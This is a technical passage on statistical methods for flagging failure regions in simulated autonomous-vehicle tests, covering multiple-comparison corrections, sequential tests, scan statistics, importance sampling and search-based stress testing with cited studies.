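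The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of cells. For a 5% familywise error rate over 100 cells, the tester flags a cell only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100 = 0.0005. As with the sample-size formula, the risks of a false flag in each cell then add up to at most 5%, even if the cells depend on one another. In the example, a cell needs at least four failures to meet the threshold, so Bonferroni flags only the bad cell.

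Holm's procedure starts with the same threshold as Bonferroni but relaxes it after each flagged cell. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/100. If it is no larger, the tester flags that cell and compares the next p-value with 0.05/99, the one after with 0.05/98, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Suppose 99 of the cells are ordinary. Until the tester flags one of them, at least 99 cells remain, so the threshold is no higher than 0.05/99. A false alarm therefore requires one of the 99 to have a p-value that small, which happens at most 5% of the time. Like Bonferroni, Holm's procedure works however the p-values depend on one another.

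Holm never flags fewer cells than Bonferroni, so there is no statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni, but the gain is small when few cells are bad. Here the second threshold is 0.000505 instead of 0.0005, and Holm would flag a cell with three failures only after flagging 56 others. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026), where effects were common, 1,798 of 2,496 tests on chatbots were significant without correction, 1,400 with Holm and 1,347 with Bonferroni. Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. *A minimally adaptive Support Line procedure* (2026) notes that Hochberg's procedure never flags fewer cells than Holm but needs a form of positive dependence, though it would make no difference in the example here.

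The tester must also decide which tests to correct together. The chatbot study divided its 2,496 tests into 16 groups of 156 and corrected each group separately. If the company tests each cell separately for collisions, rollovers and getting stuck, it has 300 tests. Correcting each failure type separately allows a 5% risk of a false alarm for each type, and so up to 15% overall.

### Limiting the share of false alarms

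Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less demanding standard, the false discovery rate. This is the average share of false alarms among the flagged cells, counting the share as 0 when no cells are flagged. *Most Powerful Test with Exact Family-Wise Error Rate Control* (2025) shows that it can never exceed the familywise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm. The share is 0 when there are no false alarms and at most 1 otherwise, so its average cannot exceed that probability.

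In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts the *m* p-values and compares the *i*-th smallest with *q* · *i*/*m*, where *q* is the permitted false discovery rate. The tester then finds the largest *i* at which the p-value is within its threshold, and flags that cell and every cell with a smaller p-value. With *q* = 10% and 100 cells, the thresholds are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on:

- The bad cell comes first and is far below 0.001.
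- The cell with 3 failures comes second, with 0.0011 against 0.002.
- The two cells with 2 failures have 0.017 against 0.003 and 0.004.
- The cells with 1 failure have 0.18 against at most 0.020, and those with none have 1 against at most 0.1.

The largest *i* is 2, so the procedure flags the bad cell and the cell with 3 failures. The second flag is a false alarm. With *q* = 5%, the second threshold would be 0.001, and the cell with 3 failures would narrowly miss being flagged.

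Half of the company's flags are false even though the limit is 10%, because the limit applies to the average over many tests. If the company repeated the whole test many times, it would flag at least one ordinary cell in about 11% of the repeats. The share of flags that are false would be at least half in those repeats and zero in the rest, for an average of about 5%.

Dependence between cells can make the share of false discoveries vary even more. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, simulated 10,000 tests at a time with a typical correlation of 0.1. The average share barely changed, but its standard deviation rose from 13% to 58% of the expected value.

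### When the cells depend on one another

If the company draws separate conditions for every run, the cells' results are independent and the procedure's guarantee holds. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (2001) that it also holds under a kind of positive dependence. Roughly, this means that a low p-value in an ordinary cell must not make high p-values in other cells more likely. Testing every cell on the same few maps would tend to produce positive dependence, because a difficult map adds failures in many cells at once.

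Comparing each cell with all the others creates some negative dependence, because a failure in one cell raises the reference rate for the rest. In *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, Lei (2026) constructed worst-case examples with normally distributed data in which negative dependence raises a nominal 10% false discovery rate to about 15%. The effect should be much smaller with 100 cells, because each contributes only about 1% of the runs used to calculate the reference rate.

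Lei's 15% applies to one-sided tests, which only look for cells that are worse than the reference. A tester who also wants to flag unusually good cells needs two-sided tests. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a two-sided case with normally distributed data in which the false discovery rate exceeds 1.04% at a nominal 1%, an excess that would hardly matter to a vehicle tester. The case disproved a belief widely held by statisticians for about twenty years, that the procedure controls this rate in two-sided tests of normally distributed data with any correlations.

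The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is valid under any dependence among the p-values. It divides every Benjamini–Hochberg threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*, which is 5.19 for 100 cells. The second threshold falls from 0.002 to 0.0004, and the procedure flags only the bad cell.

| Procedure | What it limits | Dependence allowed | Threshold for the cell with 3 failures (p-value 0.0011) | Cells flagged |
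| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonferroni, 5% | Chance of any false alarm | Any | 0.0005 | Bad cell |
| Holm, 5% | Chance of any false alarm | Any | 0.0005 | Bad cell |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | Average false share of flags | Independent or positive | 0.002 | Bad cell and one ordinary cell |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | Average false share of flags | Any | 0.0004 | Bad cell |

The choice should depend on the consequences of each error. Checking a false alarm takes some more simulation runs and perhaps a few days of an engineer's time, while a missed bad cell could mean a rollover once in 20 runs at a quarry. This favours a looser standard for deciding where to look next. Heller and Gur (2011), in *False discovery rate controlling procedures for discrete tests*, make the same case for drug safety. They searched a British database of side effects for links between 2,466 drugs and reports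 of amnesia. Experts investigate each link that such a search finds, so a few false ones are tolerable if they are a small fraction of the total.

### Bad cells that no rule flags

A test's power is the probability that it flags a bad cell. It depends on the cell's true failure rate and on the number of failures needed to flag it.

| Failures needed in 200 runs | Average false alarms among 99 ordinary cells | Chance of flagging a cell that fails 5% of the time | 2% of the time | 1% of the time |
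| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.7 | over 99.9% | 91% | 60% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 99.8% | 76% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.005 | 99% | 57% | 14% |

With Bonferroni, which requires four failures, the company would almost certainly catch the bad cell. But if a cell had a 1% failure rate, ten times the ordinary rate, the company would miss it in about six cases out of seven. Testing groups of cells together can help if a mild weakness extends across several of them.

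An unflagged cell has therefore not been shown to be safe. Krishnamachari makes the general point that a non-significant result can occur either because there is no difference or because there is too little data to detect one. To show that a cell is safe, the tester has to choose the highest acceptable failure rate in advance and then show that the upper bound on the cell's rate is below it.

Those bounds also need correcting for the number of cells. Considered alone, a cell with no failures in 200 runs has a 95% upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. For the bounds on all 100 cells to hold together with 95% confidence, each must allow only a 0.05% risk of error, which raises the bound for a cell with no failures to 3.7%. Showing that every cell's failure rate is below 1% would take 757 runs without a failure in each cell, or 75,700 in total.

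### Why p-values from small counts are lumpy

The Bonferroni correction allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, but in the example the actual chance is only about 0.5%. Failure counts are whole numbers, so the p-value drops from 0.0011 for three failures to 0.000055 for four, and the threshold of 0.0005 lies between them. A cell therefore needs four failures to be flagged, and an ordinary cell's chance of reaching four is only about a ninth of what the threshold allows. The same requirement would apply for any number of cells from 45 to about 900.

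Benjamini–Hochberg also remains valid with small counts, but it is stricter than necessary. The lecture notes *Testing Multiple Hypotheses* point out that Benjamini and Yekutieli's proof does not require continuous data. Heller and Gur explain that adding cells does not remove the excess strictness, because the gaps between possible p-values remain.

One adjustment is the mid-p-value, the average of the observed p-value and the next smaller possible one. For three failures it is about 0.0006. Heller and Gur prove that, for independent tests, using mid-p-values in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure brings the actual false discovery rate at least as close to its expected value as ordinary p-values do. The actual rate can then exceed the permitted rate, but it is never more than twice as high. In their example of ten medical studies, the procedure found seven effects with mid-p-values and five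 with ordinary ones. In the company's test at *q* = 5%, the mid-p-value would bring back the false alarm that the ordinary p-value narrowly avoids.

The tester can also leave out cells that could never be flagged. If a cell has only one run and that run fails, its p-value is 0.001, which is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005. If 40 of the 100 cells had one run each, leaving them out would raise the threshold for the other 60 to 0.0008. The tester has to choose which cells to leave out by their number of runs, without looking at the failures. The map of failures should mark the omitted cells as untested.

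More elaborate methods use the full list of possible p-values in each cell. *DiscreteFDR* (Durand, Junge and colleagues, 2019) describes free software that does this with a proven limit on the false discovery rate. These methods help mainly when the lists differ between cells. Heller and Gur prove that an earlier method of this kind flags exactly the same cells as Benjamini–Hochberg if every cell has the same possible p-values, as in the company's equal split.

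### Fresh runs for the worst cells

The worst observed cell usually looks worse than it is, because a cell can rank worst through a high failure rate, bad luck or both. If all 100 cells had a true failure rate of 0.1% and each was run 200 times, the worst would have 1.9 failures on average, an observed rate of almost 1%.

Flagging also inflates the observed failure rates of cells that really are bad. A cell with a true rate of 1% needs at least four failures, an observed rate of 2%, to pass Bonferroni's threshold. When such a cell is flagged, its observed rate is 2.3% on average. The bias almost disappears for a cell with a true rate of 5%, because such a cell is nearly always flagged.

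Corrections for multiple tests do not remove this bias, because they only determine which cells are flagged. *Data-driven controlled subgroup selection in clinical trials* (Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2026) quotes a comparison of researchers who choose a group of patients after seeing the results to someone who writes "first past the post" on a betting slip instead of naming a horse.

The remedy is fresh runs, as it is for boundaries drawn after the failures. The company makes these runs only in the flagged cells and estimates the failure rates from them alone. In 1,000 fresh runs in a cell, it should expect about 50 failures if the true rate is 5%, and one if it is 0.1%. Fifty failures would give a 95% interval of roughly 3.7% to 6.5%. The runs need to use newly drawn conditions within the cell rather than replay the earlier failures, and they should use new maps if possible.

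Fresh runs also let the company use a looser rule in the first round. Suppose it retests every cell with at least two failures, which in the example means four cells and 4,000 more runs. Because the fresh runs played no part in choosing the cells, the correction only has to cover those four, and Bonferroni's threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Five failures in 1,000 runs meet that threshold.

The second round makes mild weaknesses much easier to find. A cell with a true failure rate of 1% has a 60% chance of reaching the second round and a 97% chance of being confirmed there. Its overall chance of being confirmed is 58%, compared with 14% for the single test. Part of the gain comes from the extra runs, but most of it remains if the company keeps to the original budget. With 160 runs per cell in the first round and 4,000 runs saved for the second, the chance is still 46%.

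Müller and colleagues warn that confirming results on separate data can reduce statistical power. In a clinical trial, setting aside patients for confirmation leaves fewer for the search, and those patients cannot all come from the group that turns out to be interesting. A simulation tester can instead put every new run in the suspicious cells.

### Looking at the results before the test is finished

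Testers often watch results arrive and want to stop as soon as a cell looks bad, but checking repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a tester makes 1,000 runs in one ordinary cell and calculates the p-value only at the end, the chance of a false alarm at the 5% level is 1.9%. If the tester recalculates the p-value after every run and stops as soon as it falls to 5% or below, the chance rises to 11%. With unlimited runs, a false alarm would eventually be certain.

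One solution is to plan a few looks in advance and count each look at each cell as a separate test. Five looks at 100 cells make 500 tests, so Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0001. If the company looks after every 40 runs, it can flag a cell that has three failures by run 80 or four by run 200. A single look at run 200 would also require four failures, because the p-value drops so much between three and four failures that the stricter threshold makes no difference.

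Sequential methods allow a look after every run. The company could give each cell a score that starts at 1 and changes in the same way as the odds in the two-group calculation, which compared failure rates of 5% and 0.1%. Each failure multiplies the score by 50 and each pass by 0.95/0.999. In an ordinary cell, the average multiplier is

0.001 × 50 + 0.999 × (0.95/0.999) = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it ever reaches 2,000 to 1 in 2,000, however long the test continues. Over 100 cells, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%.

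A cell's score reaches 2,000 if the cell has three failures within 85 runs, four within 164 or five within 242. The bad cell has an 80% chance of reaching 2,000 within 85 runs, which would leave most of its runs for other work. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, uses the same kind of score but adds a lower limit, where the tester stops and accepts the cell as ordinary.

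The method works well only for failure rates near the one chosen in advance. In a cell with a true rate of 1%, the score tends to shrink, because passes lower it more than the occasional failure raises it. The company can instead average separate scores for rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, and the average has the same guarantee. The company will then need somewhat more evidence to flag a cell that fails 5% of the time.

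### Whether to correct in exploratory work

Some testers prefer not to correct for multiple comparisons when they are only looking for leads. Correction reduces false alarms but misses more real weaknesses, and the missed weaknesses matter more at this stage. Without correction, a cell with two failures has a p-value below 0.05, so the company would flag a cell with a true failure rate of 1% about 60% of the time, compared with 14% with correction.

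Correction can also seem arbitrary. Under Bonferroni, three failures in 200 runs are enough to flag a cell if the company has divided the ODD into 40 cells, but not if it has divided it into 100. Testing the 60 additional cells changes neither the evidence from that cell nor how safe the vehicle is there.

However, when more cells are compared, more of them will have two or more failures by luck alone. With 10,000 ordinary cells instead of 99, about 175 would. The engineers could not investigate them all and would probably stop taking flags seriously. Even with 100 cells, an uncorrected list would contain an average of 1.7 false alarms alongside the one real weakness.

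The objection about arbitrary cell counts applies more to Bonferroni than to Benjamini–Hochberg, whose thresholds rise with the number of cells flagged. If a tenth of the cells are clearly bad, the threshold for the one with the largest p-value among them is about a tenth of *q*, whether there are 100 cells or 10,000. The earlier two-group calculation also depends on the share of bad cells, not their number.

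Müller and colleagues trace much of the scepticism about subgroup analysis in medicine to the use of exploratory methods to support firm claims. Testers also add hidden tests when they redraw cell boundaries, and other choices can have the same effect. Krishnamachari points out that researchers who choose their measures and cutoffs after seeing the data have in effect made many more tests than they report, so dividing the significance threshold by the reported number is not enough.

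In simulation, the company can screen cells without a formal correction for multiple comparisons as long as it retests every flagged cell with fresh runs and corrects the retest results. The cutoff for the first round then depends mainly on how many retests the company can run. If it can't make fresh runs, it should correct the first results and report how many cells, definitions and boundaries it tried.

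## Finding failure regions that do not match the cells

The rules for flagging cells work best when a failure region fits inside one cell, as it did in the example (gravel, low sun, 20 to 30 km/h). Suppose instead that the sun bands are 15 degrees wide, and that the vehicle fails in 5% of runs on gravel at 25 to 35 km/h with the sun between 7.5 and 22.5 degrees high. This region is as large as one cell but covers a quarter of each of four. If the tester spreads the runs evenly within each cell, all four have a failure rate of

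0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 0.1% = 1.325%

or 2.65 expected failures in 200 runs. Under the Bonferroni correction a cell needs four failures, and the chance of flagging any given one of these cells is 27%, compared with 99% for the original bad cell. The tester has a 72% chance of flagging at least one of the four, but a single flag would point to only a quarter of the region.

Together, the four cells have 10.6 expected failures in 800 runs, compared with 0.8 if they were all ordinary. The test has produced plenty of evidence, but dividing it among the cells leaves too little in each one to notice.

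### Testing every block of neighbouring cells

Epidemiologists have the same problem with disease maps, because a cluster of cases can cross county borders. *Spatial disease clusters* (1995) describes a test that finds clusters of any size and position, regardless of borders, and applies it to leukaemia in upstate New York. The test, known as the spatial scan statistic, compares the rate inside a window with the rate outside it, for many overlapping windows. It can also be used on maps that are not geographical, and *A novel scan statistics approach for clustering identification and comparison* applies the method to positions along chromosomes.

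In the company's test, a window is a block of neighbouring sun and speed bands on one terrain. There are 10 ways to choose neighbouring sun bands and 15 to choose neighbouring speed bands, which makes 150 blocks per terrain and 750 in total.

Take a block with *c* failures in *n* runs, in a test with *C* failures in *N* runs. The failure rate is *a* = *c*/*n* inside the block, *b* = (*C* − *c*)/(*N* − *n*) outside it and *r* = *C*/*N* overall. The likelihood ratio, which *Spatial scan statistics for matched case-control data* gives for yes-or-no outcomes, is

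LR = [*a*^*c* · (1 − *a*)^(*n*−*c*) · *b*^(*C*−*c*) · (1 − *b*)^(*N*−*n*−*C*+*c*)] / [*r*^*C* · (1 − *r*)^(*N*−*C*)]

The numerator is the probability of the results if the block has its own failure rate, and the denominator is their probability if one rate applies everywhere. The scan statistic is the largest ratio among blocks with *a* greater than *b*.

Suppose the test produces 30 failures. The four cells that share the bad region contain 3, 3, 3 and 2 of them, so no cell is flagged on its own. The other 16 gravel cells contain 3 in total.

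| Block on gravel | Failures | Runs | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cell with 3 failures | 3 | 200 | 78 |
| Two neighbouring cells with 3 failures each | 6 | 400 | 8,000 |
| All four cells | 11 | 800 | 15 million |
| All 20 gravel cells | 14 | 4,000 | 220 |

The block that just encloses the region has by far the highest ratio. However, the tester picked the highest of 750 ratios, and some block will have a high ratio even if the failures are scattered at random.

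A Monte Carlo test corrects for this. The tester randomly reassigns the 30 failures among the 20,000 runs, calculates the ratio for all 750 blocks and records the largest. After 999 repeats, the p-value is *r*/(999 + 1), where *r* is now the rank of the real maximum among all 1,000. Here the real maximum would almost certainly rank first, giving a p-value of 0.001. The tester searches each random data set in the same way as the real one, so the p-value needs no further correction for the number of blocks.

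Abrams, Kleinman and Kulldorff (2010), in *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics*, explain why the test is exact. If there is no real cluster, the maximum from the real data arises in the same way as the maxima from 19 random data sets, so it has exactly a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. Using more random data sets makes the test more likely to detect a real cluster, and 999 are enough at the 5% level. A company that scans its test results every night at that level should expect a false alarm about once every 20 nights. A stricter level normally requires many more random data sets, but Abrams and colleagues found they could estimate very small p-values by fitting a Gumbel distribution, which describes maxima, to the maxima from 999 random data sets. Normal, lognormal and gamma distributions gave p-values that were too small.

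The wider search reduces statistical power surprisingly little in this example. Even a plain Bonferroni correction over all 750 blocks would require seven failures in a four-cell block, and the straddling region would produce at least that many about 90% of the time. The threshold for a single cell would remain at four failures, as it was when the company compared 100 cells.

A block can have a high ratio even when most of it is ordinary, as three quarters of this one is. Rectangular blocks also fit diagonal regions poorly. If the runs in each batch share a map, the tester should reshuffle whole batches, because reshuffling failures individually would understate how much they cluster by chance.

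Terrains have no natural order, so a scan over five terrains has 31 possible groups to consider. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016) proves that, for the score it uses, sorting a condition's categories in the right order leaves far fewer groups to check. Its method looks for groups of cases in which a model's predicted probabilities are wrong. A vehicle tester could apply it to an additive model of terrain, light and speed to find combinations that fail more often than the separate effects predict.

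### Splitting cells where the outcomes differ

A decision tree can place boundaries without a starting grid. The algorithm tries every condition and every cut point, makes the cut that best separates failures from passes, then repeats this within each resulting part. In the example, it could cut at 25 and 35 km/h. But it considers one condition at a time, so it can miss a combination of conditions that each look harmless alone. Zhong and colleagues list a 2018 method, NSGA2-DT, that combines a decision tree with an evolutionary search to test emergency braking.

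Adaptive refinement adds new runs as it splits cells. Suppose the company halves each of the four suspicious cells by sun and by speed, then does 200 new runs in each of the 16 smaller cells. It should expect about 10 failures in each of the four that make up the bad region and 0.2 in each of the other twelve. This takes 3,200 runs, whereas the same resolution over the whole ODD would take 80,000. The smaller cells match the bad region exactly only because its edges happen to lie at the midpoints of the old bands. With other edges, some of the smaller cells would still mix good and bad conditions, but less of the bad region would fall in mixed cells.

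A split, like any boundary drawn after the failures are known, needs to be tested with new runs on both sides, because the failures may have fallen on one side by chance. An algorithm that tries many cuts makes this more likely. If a cell has five chance failures and the algorithm tries halving it along each of ten independent conditions, there is a 48% probability that at least one cut puts all five in the same half.

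### Searching combinations of conditions

A cell specifies every condition the tester has chosen, but many weaknesses involve only some of them. Subgroup discovery searches combinations such as "gravel and low sun" and leaves the other conditions open. With ten conditions of five levels each, there are about 60 million such combinations, or about 147,000 if each uses at most four conditions.

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun et al., 2025) uses this approach to find groups of people for whom a prediction model works badly. For each group, it calculates a limit on how badly the model could perform on any narrower group within it. If that limit is less bad than the model's performance on the worst groups already found, the search skips the narrower groups. On census data, this cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

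Siegl and colleagues split each data set into four equal parts, one each for training the model, searching for groups, testing their significance and evaluating the results. The search returns up to 100 groups. SubROC compares each group with 1,000 random groups of the same size and balance of outcomes on the separate validation data, and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

The number of groups that pass varies widely between data sets. With the usual measure of ranking accuracy (ROC AUC), 99 of 100 groups passed on the census data, which have almost 200,000 records. Only 22 of 100 passed on a bank's data set with 45,000 records, and none of 41 passed on a data set with 690. The search must also favor larger groups. When it did not, the top groups had only about 25 members each, and 1 of the 25 top groups across five data sets was significant.

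In another test, they planted a fault by reversing the model's predictions for 54 people. When the search used ROC AUC, its top-ranked groups closely matched these people. When it used two other accuracy measures, it returned no group that overlapped much with them.

A vehicle tester would need to change two details of SubROC. First, if the score is the failure rate, the random comparison groups should match the real group only in size, because groups with the same balance of passes and failures would all have the same score. Second, SubROC allows a p-value of zero when no random group scores as high as the real one, so the tester would need to include the real group in the count, as in the scan statistic. A single significant group among 100 would need a p-value of about 0.0001 to pass the correction. 1,000 random groups are too few to show that, but more than 10,000 would be enough.

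### Surrogate models of the failure boundary

A surrogate model is a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes less computation to run. The tester trains it on completed runs to predict a result, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle, from the exact conditions. The points where the prediction crosses the failure limit form an estimated failure boundary, which can be diagonal or curved. The tester then runs new simulations near that boundary or where the predictions are least certain, retrains the model and repeats. Zhong and colleagues list a 2018 study that used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses runs in this way, to look for the critical boundaries of an adaptive cruise control system.

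A tester who simply counts predicted failures gets a biased rate if the surrogate is wrong. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* corrects the predictions in each cell with real runs:

estimated rate = share of *n* real runs that failed + *α* · (average prediction for *m* sets of conditions − average prediction for the *n* real runs)

Here *m* is much larger than *n*, and *α* sets the weight of the predictions. If the surrogate is too optimistic, both averages are too low by the same expected amount, and the error cancels. The error does not cancel if the tester trained the surrogate on the same *n* runs, because the surrogate fits those runs better than new ones.

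The reduction in real runs depends on the correlation *ρ* between predictions and real outcomes. With a very large *m*, the variance is multiplied by 1 − *ρ*². At a correlation of 0.9, each real run is as informative as about five runs without the predictions, but at 0.3 it is equivalent to only 1.1. Rare failures are hard to predict exactly, so a surrogate may be much more useful for choosing where to run the simulator than for reducing the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate.

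### Importance sampling

A tester can also sample dangerous conditions more often and correct for it afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density of conditions *x* in actual use, and *q*(*x*) is the density from which the tester draws them, each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) failures:

estimated rate = (1/*n*) · Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), summed over the runs that failed

Return to the original example, in which the bad region fills one cell with a weight of 0.5%. The company makes half of its 20,000 runs in that cell and draws the rest from the operational profile. It should expect about 512 failures, a raw rate of 2.6%. Conditions in the bad cell were 100.5 times as likely to be tested as under the operational profile, so each of the 502.5 expected failures there counts as 1/100.5. Conditions elsewhere were half as likely, so each of the other 9.95 counts as 2. The corrected rate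 is

(502.5/100.5 + 9.95 × 2) / 20,000 = 0.1245%

which is the true overall rate. The typical error is 26% larger than with ordinary random sampling, though, because the ordinary cells cause most of the failures and received only half the usual runs.

The best choice of *q* follows from a result in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). It draws only conditions that cause failures, in proportion to how common they are in use. Every run would then fail and count as exactly the true failure rate, so the estimate would have no random error. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the failure region and the failure rate, but a learned approximation can still help. The main danger is that *q* leaves out part of the failure region, which makes the estimate too low without any sign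 of the error in the runs.

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested the driver-assistance system OpenPilot on a simulated highway with five other vehicles and varying weather. They counted a run as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. Their first step was multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method keeps the runs that came closest to a collision, varies their conditions, keeps the closest of the new runs, and repeats. If there are four levels of closeness, the last being failure, and one in ten of the runs at each stage reaches the next level, the failure rate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000.

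The measured rate was indeed about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or roughly one failure per 1,250 miles. Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of ordinary runs, but was less efficient for events more common than about 1 in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a model on the failures to generate more of them, choosing one whose probability density can be calculated exactly so that they could still apply the correction. For dangerous events, the model's estimates had about a hundredth of the variance of ordinary sampling. All these rates depend on how realistic the simulated traffic and weather are, and the simulator did not model the radar that most cars with OpenPilot use.

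### Two searches on a commercial truck

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure. It treats a run as a series of small disturbances, such as errors in the perceived position of another vehicle, and trains a learning algorithm to choose them. At each time step, the algorithm's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so less likely disturbances earn less. If the run ends without a collision, the algorithm receives a large penalty that grows with the smallest distance between the vehicles. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the penalty is large enough, the most probable series of disturbances that causes a collision earns the highest total reward.

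In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues reported the first use of this method on a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while random errors distort its perceived position. The study also used diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous error sequences found so far (here, the worst 30%), generates new ones and repeats.

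| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Evaluation runs with a collision | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 0 | 2,000 | 0% | 26 hours |
| Adaptive stress testing | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | 14 hours |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 1,000 | 300 | 3.1% | 17 hours |

The times do not include the runs that Warner and colleagues used to tune adaptive stress testing. Even so, both searches found collisions that ordinary sampling did not. A simple textbook driving model collided in 40.1% of ordinary runs in the same comparison, so the scenario was not easy.

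None of the 2,000 ordinary runs ended in a collision, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the truck's failure rate. Neither 94.6% nor 3.1% is that rate, and the searches do not show how far below the bound it lies. The error distribution was also deliberately pessimistic, representing the largest errors that a safety specification would allow rather than measurements from the truck's sensors.

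Adaptive stress testing kept finding much the same failure, a problem known as mode collapse. An analysis sorted 300 of its collisions into three groups, and replaying a typical error sequence from each group caused collisions in every scenario tested. The diffusion model produced only nine collisions, but they involved much more probable errors. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the other vehicle.

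### Why failure counts from a search are not rates

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) measured how far a search can distort failure rates. They simulated a car crossing an intersection while a second vehicle approached from one of four directions. To find the true rates, they ran ordinary Monte Carlo on a computer cluster for three weeks, with more than 700 million runs for one direction. They then trained a diffusion model for each direction and used it to generate sensor errors.

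| Second vehicle comes from | True failure rate | Share of generated runs that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South | 0.000145% | 21.3% |
| West | 0.0022% | 0.9% |
| East | 0.0093% | 1.6% |
| North | 0.076% | 0.5% |

The safest direction has the highest share of failures in the search and the most dangerous has the lowest, so a tester who ranked the directions by the search results would get these two backwards.

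A tester could correct these shares if the sampling probabilities were known, but many searches do not provide them. In a genetic search, for example, the probability of testing a particular set of conditions depends on everything the search has tried before.

### SimFusion

Search methods still need many runs, and realistic simulators are slow. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) reduce simulation time by combining a fast, simple simulator with a slow, detailed one. They first ran 592 scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on pass or fail. During a genetic search, SimFusion runs a scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the slow one otherwise. The final failure counts include only failures that the slow simulator confirms.

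The study covers two driving systems and three scenarios, with six searches for each method. All methods had the same time limit in each scenario. The surrogate method predicts how dangerous a scenario is and skips the slow simulator when the prediction is clear.

| Average confirmed failures per search | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
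| Pedestrian crosses the road | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway lane change | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

On average, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the slow simulator alone, with 31% fewer slow runs. It also found 17% to 22% more failures than a version that chose the simulator at random, so Sorokin and colleagues attribute the gain to the classifier. But in the lane-change scenario, most of the gain seems to come from having a fast simulator, because on those figures the random version would have found about 36 failures per search, more than twice as many as the slow simulator alone.

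The fast simulator also misses failures. The two simulators gave the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but both produced a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios. When the experimenters took a sample of scenarios that had been run only in the fast simulator and had passed, and reran them in the slow one, 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed. A cell that shows no failures in SimFusion's records may still contain many, and a tester who wants its failure rate needs new runs in the slow simulator.

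### What "failure coverage" measures

Search studies often report how much of the range of failures they have covered, but they mean different things by it.

| Study | Meaning of coverage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norden and colleagues | Finding all of the likely failure scenarios | A goal, with no figure |
| Wang and colleagues | How fully the generated failures span the true range of failures, known from Monte Carlo | 43% to 90% |
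| Warner and colleagues | No formal measure | – |
| Sorokin and colleagues | Share of failure clusters that a method reached, with clusters formed from all methods' failures | 88% to 100% for SimFusion |

None of these definitions measures the share of the ODD that a search tested. Wang and colleagues' definition is the most informative because it has an independent standard, but few testers can carry out the hundreds of millions of runs needed to obtain one.

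SimFusion's 100% in the cut-in scenario means that it reached every cluster that any of the four methods found, so a kind of failure that all four missed does not lower the figure. SimFusion also supplied about half of the failures in the pedestrian scenario, so it strongly influenced which clusters existed. Warner and colleagues call the diffusion model's failures more diverse than those from adaptive stress testing, but they sorted only the stress-testing failures into groups.

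### Turning a search result into a cell

A grid and a search work well together if the tester uses the search to decide where to draw a cell and ordinary sampling to measure it. Suppose a search returns 40 rollovers, most of them on gravel at 25 to 35 km/h with the sun 7.5 to 22.5 degrees above the horizon. The tester makes this combination a new cell and fixes its boundaries. If each of the four old cells it overlaps has a weight of 1%, and use is spread evenly within them, the new cell also has a weight of 1%.

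The tester then measures the new cell's failure rate with fresh runs, as for a flagged cell. The tester draws the conditions for these runs from the operational profile within the cell, without steering them towards failure.

Cells must not overlap, so the tester also removes the new cell from the four old ones, leaving three quarters of each. These remainders need fresh runs too, because the tester drew the new boundary around known failures, and the old runs left outside it would make the remainders look safer than they are.

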